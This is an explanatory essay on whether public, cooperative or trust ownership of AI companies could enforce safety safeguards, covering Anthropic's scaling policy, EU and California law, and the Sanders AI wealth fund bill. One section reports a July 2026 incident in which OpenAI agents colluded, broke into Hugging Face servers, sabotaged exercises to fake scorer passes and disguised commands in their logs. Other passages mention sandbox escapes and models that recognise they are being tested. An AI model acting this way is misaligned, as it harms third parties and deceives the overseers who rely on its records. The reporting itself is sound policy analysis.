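# Could collective ownership and democratic control enforce AI safeguards from the bottom up?

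## What would it mean for people to own and control AI together?

Collective ownership of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a public body, cooperative, trust or community, rather than private investors, owns AI systems or the companies that build them. The idea is part of a much older argument over who should own factories, railways and mines. It entered mainstream American politics in June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would move half the shares of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic into a public fund, as Fortune (2026) reported.

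Some supporters of collective ownership want a share of the profits, and others want a say over what happens to jobs. Ownership could also affect safety, because the companies that build the strongest AI systems also write, apply and change most of the safeguards on them. An owner that answered to the public might insist on a safeguard that a profit-seeking owner would drop, but it might also be unwilling or unable to do so.

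### What there is to own

In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political scientist Markus Furendal (2024) points out that nobody can own machine learning itself, because it is a body of mathematical methods. People can own things made with it, most importantly trained models.

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights until its output improves. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, and the cost keeps most organisations out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The few organisations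 that train the most capable models of their time are called frontier developers.

Most frontier developers keep their best weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so researchers can study it and people with little money can adapt it, for instance to a minority language. But the developer can never recall the weights, and a determined user can remove the model's safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models usually trail the private frontier by only several months.

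### What a safeguard looks like

A safeguard is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. A product launch in November 2026 illustrates most of the kinds in use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model: Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is available to organisations that apply and pass a check.

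Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests or by keeping particular skills weak. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited the model's gains in research skills that could speed up AI development. Other safeguards are tests before release. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design examined Mythos 5.2 from outside the company, and Anthropic ran its own trials in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, the new models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes a good score harder to trust.

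Classifiers, programs that screen requests, limit how Fable can be used. They block most biology research and the writing of software exploits. Monitoring searches across many requests for patterns of misuse that no single message would reveal. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the weights or copying what the model can do. Anthropic says its defences against distillation, the practice of training a rival model on Claude's outputs, cut the data that copiers collected by 90% to 99%.

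The company can also change all of this. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version explained that the company had chosen a wide safety margin, which meant the classifiers would still block some harmless work. Two months later, early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. It may well be right, since a better classifier makes fewer mistakes, but the decision was still the company's to make.

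### Owning without controlling

Many lawyers and philosophers describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights, though in everyday speech an owner is the person in charge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this "bundle theory" holds that a person's property is whatever set of entitlements the law grants in that case, and the main evidence for the theory is how much those sets vary. Opponents reply that property has a settled core of meaning, at least for land and movable goods.

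Three of the rights matter most for AI. The owner of a model may decide what happens to it, including when to release it and with which safeguards, may take the income from it, and may transfer it by selling or licensing the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* stresses how freely private owners may decide what happens to their property: they need not explain themselves, do not act as officials of society, and may hand the right to decide to somebody else.

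The law can separate the right to income from the right to make decisions. Non-voting shares give their holders income but no vote. A golden share gives its holder a veto over named decisions, whatever its financial value. So "the public should own AI" might mean that the public receives income from AI, can veto certain decisions about it, or both.

Control is the practical power to decide what a developer does. (AI researchers also use the word for the ability to steer or halt an AI system.) In large companies, control can be separate from ownership. Thousands of people may hold shares, each with a stake too small to justify the effort of studying the business, while the managers work there every day, have the information and draw up the plans. Furendal observes that ownership of such a company is already collective in a sense, but that the managers and executives arguably hold the real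 control. At Meta, by contrast, one owner has control. Its shares trade publicly, but a special class of stock leaves the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, as controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive. An outsider who bought a large block of ordinary Meta shares would therefore have very little say in the company's decisions, despite receiving plenty of income.

Control can also exist without ownership. Health and safety law stops a factory's owner from having workers use machines in particularly dangerous ways, and the state need not own the factory to enforce it. Who owns AI is therefore a separate question from who can stop an unsafe act, and answering one may not answer the other.

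### Six ways to own it together

Proposals for collective ownership use six main forms, which differ most in who gets to vote. A cooperative belongs to its workers, customers or suppliers, and each member usually has one vote regardless of how much money they put in.

| Form | Who holds the property | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| State shareholding | A government or public fund, beside private shareholders | Officials or fund trustees vote the public's shares; citizens vote only in elections |
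| Public enterprise | The state, outright | Ministers or a public board; citizens vote only in elections |
| Worker cooperative | The people who work there | Each worker |
| User cooperative | The customers | Each customer who joins |
| Trust | Trustees, for a stated purpose or named beneficiaries | The trustees; the founding document settles who appoints them |
| Commons | A community that shares the resource | Its members, under rules they make themselves |

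How much control a state shareholding gives the public depends on its size. Tech Policy Press suggests that AI companies might come to welcome a state stake of 1, 2 or 5 percent as "political insurance", a way of telling citizens that they share in the windfall. A stake that small would hardly let the public overrule anyone.

Public enterprise includes nationalising an existing company and, less drastically, creating a public option, a publicly run AI service offered alongside private ones. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) favours the public option over shareholding, arguing that taxes can share out the wealth while public institutions build and run their own models.

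Trusts are unusual because they need no electorate. *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, favours purpose trusts, which bind trustees to an aim rather than to enriching particular people. Many trusts with different aims could exist side by side, so no government could redirect them all at once. However, the public would depend on the trustees.

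A commons, the arrangement for which the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work is best known, differs from an open-weight release, though the two are easy to confuse. *AI as commons* argues that the community keeps democratic control in a genuine commons, whereas companies increasingly co-opt models labeled "open-source." People who download a model get a copy of it but no vote on the next one.

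### Why state ownership can still be top-down

Bottom-up enforcement means that the people who do the work, use the system or bear its risks create and enforce the safeguards. In a top-down arrangement, government or company leaders make the decisions, and everyone else learns of them afterwards. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) gives examples of how the bottom-up approach could work, such as local AI councils, public audits and data that communities manage cooperatively.

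Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (July 2026) argues that state ownership may not belong with the first kind. Nationalising a company changes who holds the stock, while democratising it changes who decides how the technology develops and what people use it for, and the procedure for deciding. The article says the left has debated ownership at length but mostly ignored this procedure because it assumes that a state-owned AI would reflect the popular will, which the article says "borders on pure fantasy". Part of its evidence is that Donald Trump has also argued for large federal stakes in AI companies.

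Events in Washington make the worry fairly concrete. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026), which defends public shareholding, describes federal agencies using a growing number of equity deals to influence corporate decisions well beyond what their old arm's-length methods allowed. This control is real, but it is exercised from the top down, by the White House. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank on the other side of politics, similarly argues that whether the state takes over a company outright or only buys a stake, government ends up directing the technology through plans and pressure. R Street concludes that the state should stay out, while the Jacobin article argues for public ownership with different people making the decisions.

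To decide who should own and control AI, the article would start by asking whom AI development affects, and how deeply. That works reasonably well for jobs, since one can identify the workers a model might replace and give them a vote, but much less well for the gravest safety risks. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, everyone is at risk, including people in countries without AI companies, and no cooperative has a membership that broad.

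### The case from democracy

Furendal offers two arguments from democracy for collective ownership, and they differ in strength.

The first argument starts from the small number of people who now decide the future of AI. Voters can influence them only indirectly, through laws and public research money. Even if these executives were conscientious and wanted exactly what the public wants, Furendal thinks that would not be enough, because nobody authorised them to decide and nobody can hold them to account. Furendal also borrows an analogy from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that whatever justifies democracy in the state justifies it in economic enterprises too. People should have a say in decisions that apply to them, so perhaps they should own the enterprise, or at least have seats on its board.

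People can have a say in AI without owning it. A parliament can pass a binding safety law on the voters' authority without holding shares in any AI company. Furendal seems aware of this and writes only that democratising AI "might very well require" a change of ownership.

The second argument, which tries to close this gap, is that very rich companies help shape the rules that govern them. They lobby, and they can take their investment elsewhere. The prospect of losing that investment can rule out some policies before anyone votes on them, as when countries cut taxes to keep mobile capital. If AI makes a few companies far richer, it could give them this kind of power over governments. Redistribution would not solve the problem, because it moves money but leaves strategic decisions with the same people. Regulation would not solve it either, because the companies could weaken the regulator.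 Changing who owns the companies would address the problem at its source.

This is the better argument, though a liberal could reply that anyone who fears concentrated power should hesitate to merge the richest companies with the state. Furendal grants that a small political elite could abuse "collective" ownership where the state is not democratic. This objection applies more to nationalisation than to cooperatives or trusts. Other critics expect collective ownership to slow innovation. Furendal answers that a public project on the scale of the Apollo programme could compete for talent, and that voters should decide the right pace of progress.

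Furendal concludes that fixing the real faults of private ownership does not necessarily mean abandoning it, and that the case for going beyond regulation is strongest where private power threatens the institutions that are supposed to secure justice and democracy. Furendal also notes that nationalising Silicon Valley might empower Americans but would leave most of the world with no influence.

Safety hardly figures in either argument. Furendal gives it a footnote, which says that a risk to human existence would be a reason to control access to compute, and accepts that a democratic public might choose to develop AI quickly. A collective could have every right to govern AI and still fail to prevent an unsafe act. To make a safeguard hold, it needs five things at once:

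1. The members want the safeguard. Public employees' pension funds own shares on behalf of ordinary workers, yet, as Schneier on Security remarks, the duty to make money overwhelms any intention to steer companies towards the public interest.
2. Their decision binds. Every other shareholder in Meta could vote for a safeguard and Zuckerberg could still defeat it.
3. They can see a breach. A user of Fable notices when a classifier blocks a request, but not when it lets a stranger's dangerous one through.
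4. They can stop it. A cooperative that had published its model's weights could vote to withdraw the model, and the downloaded copies would go on running.
5. The rule reaches every developer able to cause the harm. If a publicly owned company holds back a dangerous model and an open-weight rival catches up, the public has bought itself several months.

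## Why look beyond the safeguards that companies set themselves?

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework that lists the dangers the company will watch for, the tests it will run and the steps it will take if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anyone who wants the public to take over these decisions has to explain where the frameworks fall short, and why a law could not fix those shortcomings with less disruption than changing who owns the company.

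### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and other companies followed. Anthropic's latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets four thresholds for what a model can do. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it could replace the few world-class experts whom a well-funded team would need to invent new weapons of this kind. The third covers AI systems with enough access and ability to deceive that they could carry out serious sabotage, for instance by tampering with the training of their successors.

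The fourth threshold, automated research, has the most exact definition. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly doubling the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and get three times as much out of each unit, the yearly gain is ninefold. At double the pace, it would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has seen in current ones.

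Anthropic promises a set of responses for each threshold. For the first, it commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its current ones, including classifiers, checks on trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights. The company also publishes recommendations for the whole industry that are stricter than its own plans. Under these recommendations, a developer with a model past the fourth threshold should be able to show that even its own chief executive could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

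Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff experts write a Risk Report on the company's models, covering the test results, the safeguards and the remaining danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors. The board and trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make Anthropic's share of the danger relatively small. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if the public version of a report on a model past the fourth threshold omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

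Employees have some power to check all this. At least 200 of them see the full report, and any employee can report a breach anonymously. But they do not vote on the policy. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in under three years, five of them in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 made the biggest change in February 2026, when it dropped this unconditional promise. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

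Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might. This freedom to revise is largely what critics object to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes that a document the company can rewrite at any time amounts to a plan, and that Anthropic is asking outsiders to trust it. The post also thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the old promise.

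The trust may not provide the outside check that the policy lacks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, thezvi reports that the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and that they and employees can together overrule the trust. A safeguard at Anthropic therefore lasts only as long as a fairly small group wants to keep it.

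Outsiders sometimes catch errors. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report understated how fast the company's AI development was accelerating. METR could not publish its more detailed estimates because Anthropic had redacted them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster.

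### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies accepted four layers of control: technical controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor to check them again, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

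The companies set deadlines later, agreeing on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date.

An auditor who reports to directors adds to a framework like Anthropic's, where outside review is mostly optional. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common testing method. The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

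Earlier promises suggest that such commitments may not last. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some said yes, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Several companies had made progress by then, but it was unclear whether they would have done the same work without the commitments.

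### The July 2026 break-in

The hardest test of a company's own safeguards so far took place inside OpenAI. On 8 July 2026, the company launched tens of thousands of AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another but did not. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both safety organisations.

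OpenAI had mistakenly given some agents exercises with no solution. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents found they could leave messages for one another through a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others. Some agents sabotaged their own exercises to get information for the group.

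On 10 July an agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The next day agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of those active on the board at the time. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fake a pass.

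The agents also tried to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised at least one command as a different one. The disguises were small and meant to fool the scorer rather than human overseers. Even so, a human overseer would read the transcripts to find out what an agent has done, so any owner who relied on them could be misled.

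The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They report that, apart from the cuts they flag in the text, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. But OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned fixes or a later compromise of its systems. METR now wants outsiders to go further and establish whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

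A change of owner alone would probably not have prevented the break-in, because nobody at OpenAI chose to let the agents communicate, and a public laboratory can misconfigure a test as easily as a private one. A new owner could have helped afterwards by giving the investigators the wider scope they lacked.

### When a government objects to a safeguard

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a company would defend a safeguard when doing so could hurt its business. Anthropic held a $200 million defence contract and barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused. In March 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Under the designation, the Pentagon would remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and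 contractors could not use them in defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the two lawsuits that followed, one for each statute Hegseth had used.

Anthropic won the first case in August, when a federal court in California set aside one designation. The court found that the statute behind it covers sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had only enforced the terms of a contract in good faith. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

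It lost the second on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. On this reading, a safeguard that a developer builds into a model can itself be the security risk. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions officials dislike. In a court filing quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials similarly argued that no company can keep a promise of safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can bring this penalty.

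Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not decided when Morse wrote on 20 November, so the second designation remained in force.

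The dispute is awkward for supporters of state ownership. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse the government's terms and sue. If the same administration had held a controlling stake in Anthropic, it could have replaced the directors and removed both restrictions without a lawsuit. But Anthropic could also afford to refuse. The appeals judges remarked that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. A company that depended on defence contracts might have given way.

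### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept

OpenAI tried to solve the problem of ownership through its corporate structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a commercial arm that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

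The foundation nevertheless kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It also kept the Safety and Security Committee, which can demand safety measures and halt a model's release. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders. OpenAI accepted these terms in negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states and could have contested the change.

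This arrangement is strong on paper, and it shows that a body with a minority of the shares can have the final say. But when the new structure began, almost everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Earlier, in November 2023, the nonprofit's board had used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days.

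A power to halt releases could not have prevented the July break-in, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

### Does the market capture its critics?

The computer security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think the problem goes beyond any one company's rules. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what corporations would do with AI and promised to do better, but that each company became a giant that protects investors' value instead of the public interest. They argue that if even these founders gave in, choosing better founders will not help, and the incentives have to change. If the companies fail financially, Schneier and Sanders want the state to turn them into public laboratories.

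In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the economists O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues also argue that competition, profit and speed work against safety. British researchers at the think tank Common Wealth add that consulting the public does not change who decides. Common Wealth's *Take Back the Future* (2024) gives the example of Meta, which declined or did not act on more than 40% of the recommendations from the board it created to review its decisions about online content.

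The history of Anthropic's framework fits this account quite well. The company once promised to hold back a dangerous model, and it now says it cannot promise this alone because of what other developers might do. But the pressure it describes comes from rivals, and a public laboratory would have rivals too. Public ownership would remove the shareholders, which matters if the motive was profit. If the motive was fear of falling behind more careless developers, the new owners could easily share it. The published record does not show which motive counted for more.

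Defenders of the companies can also point to behaviour that one would not expect if the companies were simply captured. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments, and Anthropic reported four. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published on thezvi, includes a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei lists decisions that disadvantaged the company, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the Pentagon. Calvin's criticisms include the abandoned promise, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law on AI.

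Disclosing the failures deserves some credit, since a company that cared only about its share price would have been tempted to keep quiet. But the disclosures are weak evidence of how many failures occur, because the public hears only about those a company noticed and chose to report. The draft bill is an example of what Furendal fears, a rich company helping to write the rules that will bind it. It may also have contained sensible rules, and thezvi judges it stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others.

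### What the law already requires

The European Union and California already regulate the largest developers, whoever owns them. Collective ownership would have to protect people better than these laws do, or add something to them.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, examine models, require developers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most developers rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. But the duties apply to models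 on the European market, so it is less certain that they cover a model that a company uses only internally.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also give the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

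California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Lawsuits are a better tool for the attorney general because they can bring out documents and lead to court orders. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

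Under California's SB 53, each developer decides how safe its models must be and breaks the law if it fails to meet its own standard. This gives developers a legal reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the document it uses to comply with SB 53. Calvin complains that the compliance document is weaker and places no binding limits on the use of models inside the company.

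Still, the two laws cover every large developer that does business in those places, which no owner of a single company can do. But they largely let each developer decide how much danger is acceptable, and they do less to reveal what happens inside a company before someone reports it. A collective owner could try to set the acceptable level of danger itself and put its own people where they can watch the work.

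## What could the public do with half the shares in the AI companies?

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate. It would give the American public half the stock of every large AI company in the country, held in a sovereign wealth fund, which is a pool of investments that belongs to a state. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

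The bill has made little progress. In August the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) listed one sponsor and no action since the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be friendlier. KSL's *Progressive Democrat Abdul El-Sayed wins Michigan Senate race* reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that one of the new senators, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned on a stronger version of the plan. President Trump could still veto the bill.

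### Which companies would pay

The bill covers AI data centres, the chips and other equipment that go into them, advanced robotics, and "AI services". "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a figure the EU also uses. A company owes the tax once its yearly receipts from these businesses pass $200 million.

The test therefore depends on a company's sales rather than on how dangerous its AI is. A maker of warehouse robots could have to give the public half its stock, while a well-funded laboratory that trained a hazardous model would be exempt if it sold nothing.

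Companies with large businesses outside AI, such as Google and Meta, would have 90 days to split off the AI part, and the public would receive half of that part only. The separated company could not share a director with any organisation outside the AI business. At OpenAI, this would end the overlap between the company's board and the board of the nonprofit foundation that oversees it. Another clause bars any entity engaged in other business from "holding" an AI company, but the bill does not define "hold". Read broadly, the clause would require the foundation to give up its shares, and perhaps its power to halt a release.

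### What half the votes can do

The bill accepts only newly issued stock as payment for the tax. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company issues 100 new shares to the fund, which then holds half of the 200. An investor who held 10% now holds 5%. If the company later issues 20 more shares to investors or staff, it must issue another 20 to the fund. A company that underpays owes a penalty in stock large enough to raise the fund's holding to at least 60%.

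The fund would receive every class of share in proportion, so founders whose shares carry extra votes could lose majority control. Suppose a founder has 10 shares with ten votes each, and other investors have 90 shares with one vote each. The founder controls 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%. After the tax, the fund has a matching set of shares with 190 votes, and the founder's 100 votes are 26% of the new total of 380. Mark Zuckerberg could no longer outvote everyone else at whatever company took over Meta's AI business.

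Giving the fund half of every class of stock could also weaken arrangements meant to protect safety. If Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors through its own class, the fund would hold half of that class too, and the trust could no longer choose those directors alone.

If every shareholder votes and the private ones all oppose the fund, the vote ties at 100 to 100 and the motion fails. The fund could therefore stop a merger that the managers want, but it could not pass its own motion without at least one vote from a private shareholder.

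Private shareholders do not always vote the same way, or vote at all. Under the default rules in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, an ordinary motion needs a majority of the shares represented at the meeting. If the fund owns 100 of a company's 200 shares and the owners of 10 private shares stay away, the fund has 100 votes out of 190 and wins. Changing the company's charter is harder because it generally needs a majority of all existing shares. The fund would therefore be strongest in a company with thousands of small shareholders, and weakest where the founders and a few allied investors own the other half.

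Board seats also depend on how the other shareholders vote. In *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate speech, Sanders (2026) promised the government "equal representation" on each board, but the bill gives the fund only as many directors as its shares "entitle" it to elect. Each seat usually goes to the candidate with the most votes, so the fund might win every seat if the other shareholders split their votes, or deadlock with them if they vote together. An even split of the seats is a plausible compromise, but the bill does not guarantee it.

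### Who would cast the public's votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, based in the Treasury, would vote the fund's shares and pick its directors. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair and for three members representing labour, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The House speaker would supply the lists for the vice-chair and for two members with experience of managing public funds and protecting privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party.

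Commissioners would serve five years. They could not own a stake in a covered company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving. The lists would be a check on a president who faced a hostile Congress, as Trump will from January. They would matter much less when one party held both the White House and Congress.

The bill lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

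The new commission might escape this ruling, since it would vote shares instead of issuing regulations or suing people. But the court also said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, which fairly describes using shares to impose Congress's goals on a company. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who support the bill, say in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the commission follows the model of the Federal Reserve. The court protected the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day, but because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

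The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has other ways to limit a president's influence, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present or more than a bare majority to act. The bill has neither rule. If the commission needed five votes out of seven, at least one would have to come from outside the largest party. But three commissioners could then prevent the fund from backing a safeguard.

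Citizens could check some of the commission's work, because it would have to publish its votes as a shareholder every quarter, company by company. The rule for the boardroom, where most of the relevant decisions happen, is much weaker. It requires a yearly report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so read literally, the report would cover nobody. This looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily fix. Even then, the report would leave out important information that the company had not made public, which would often include the test results for an unreleased model.

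### How a dangerous model could get through

Suppose a company's tests suggest its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The chief executive thinks the safeguards are good enough to release the model, but the commission wants a delay.

The public's directors first have to find out what the tests showed. They could ask for the results, and in *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz count this direct access to information as an advantage of ownership over regulation. It is an advantage, but the bill does not require managers to bring any particular model to the board, and directors cannot ask for the results of a test they have not heard of.

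The commission must then want the delay enough to insist on it. Its legal goals are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank them, so a majority could hold back the model for public safety or release it because the company needed the revenue.

If the commission does insist, the bill removes a legal obstacle. Directors normally owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who might sue if a board gave up a large profit for no benefit to them. The bill allows the public's directors to pursue the five goals even when this costs the shareholders money, and it shields the resulting board decisions from legal challenge. A private director who agreed with the delay could therefore vote for it with less fear of a lawsuit.

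The vote may never happen. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers but do not normally vote on products, and boards leave most product decisions to managers. Anthropic's board, for instance, has to approve a release only in certain cases.

Suppose the public holds five of the ten seats on a company's board. If the company's rules require the board to approve every release, the public's directors can block one with a five-to-five tie. If the rules leave releases to the chief executive, the public's directors need a sixth vote to intervene. Sacking the chief executive would also take six votes.

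The fund might therefore best use its shares to change that rule before any dangerous model exists. It would need a private ally or something to trade. For example, managers who wanted the fund's support for a merger might accept a requirement that the board approve releases. Congress could spare the commission this bargaining by writing that requirement into the bill.

A rule about one company's releases would still not cover internal tests, such as the one behind OpenAI's July break-in, or a rival's similar model.

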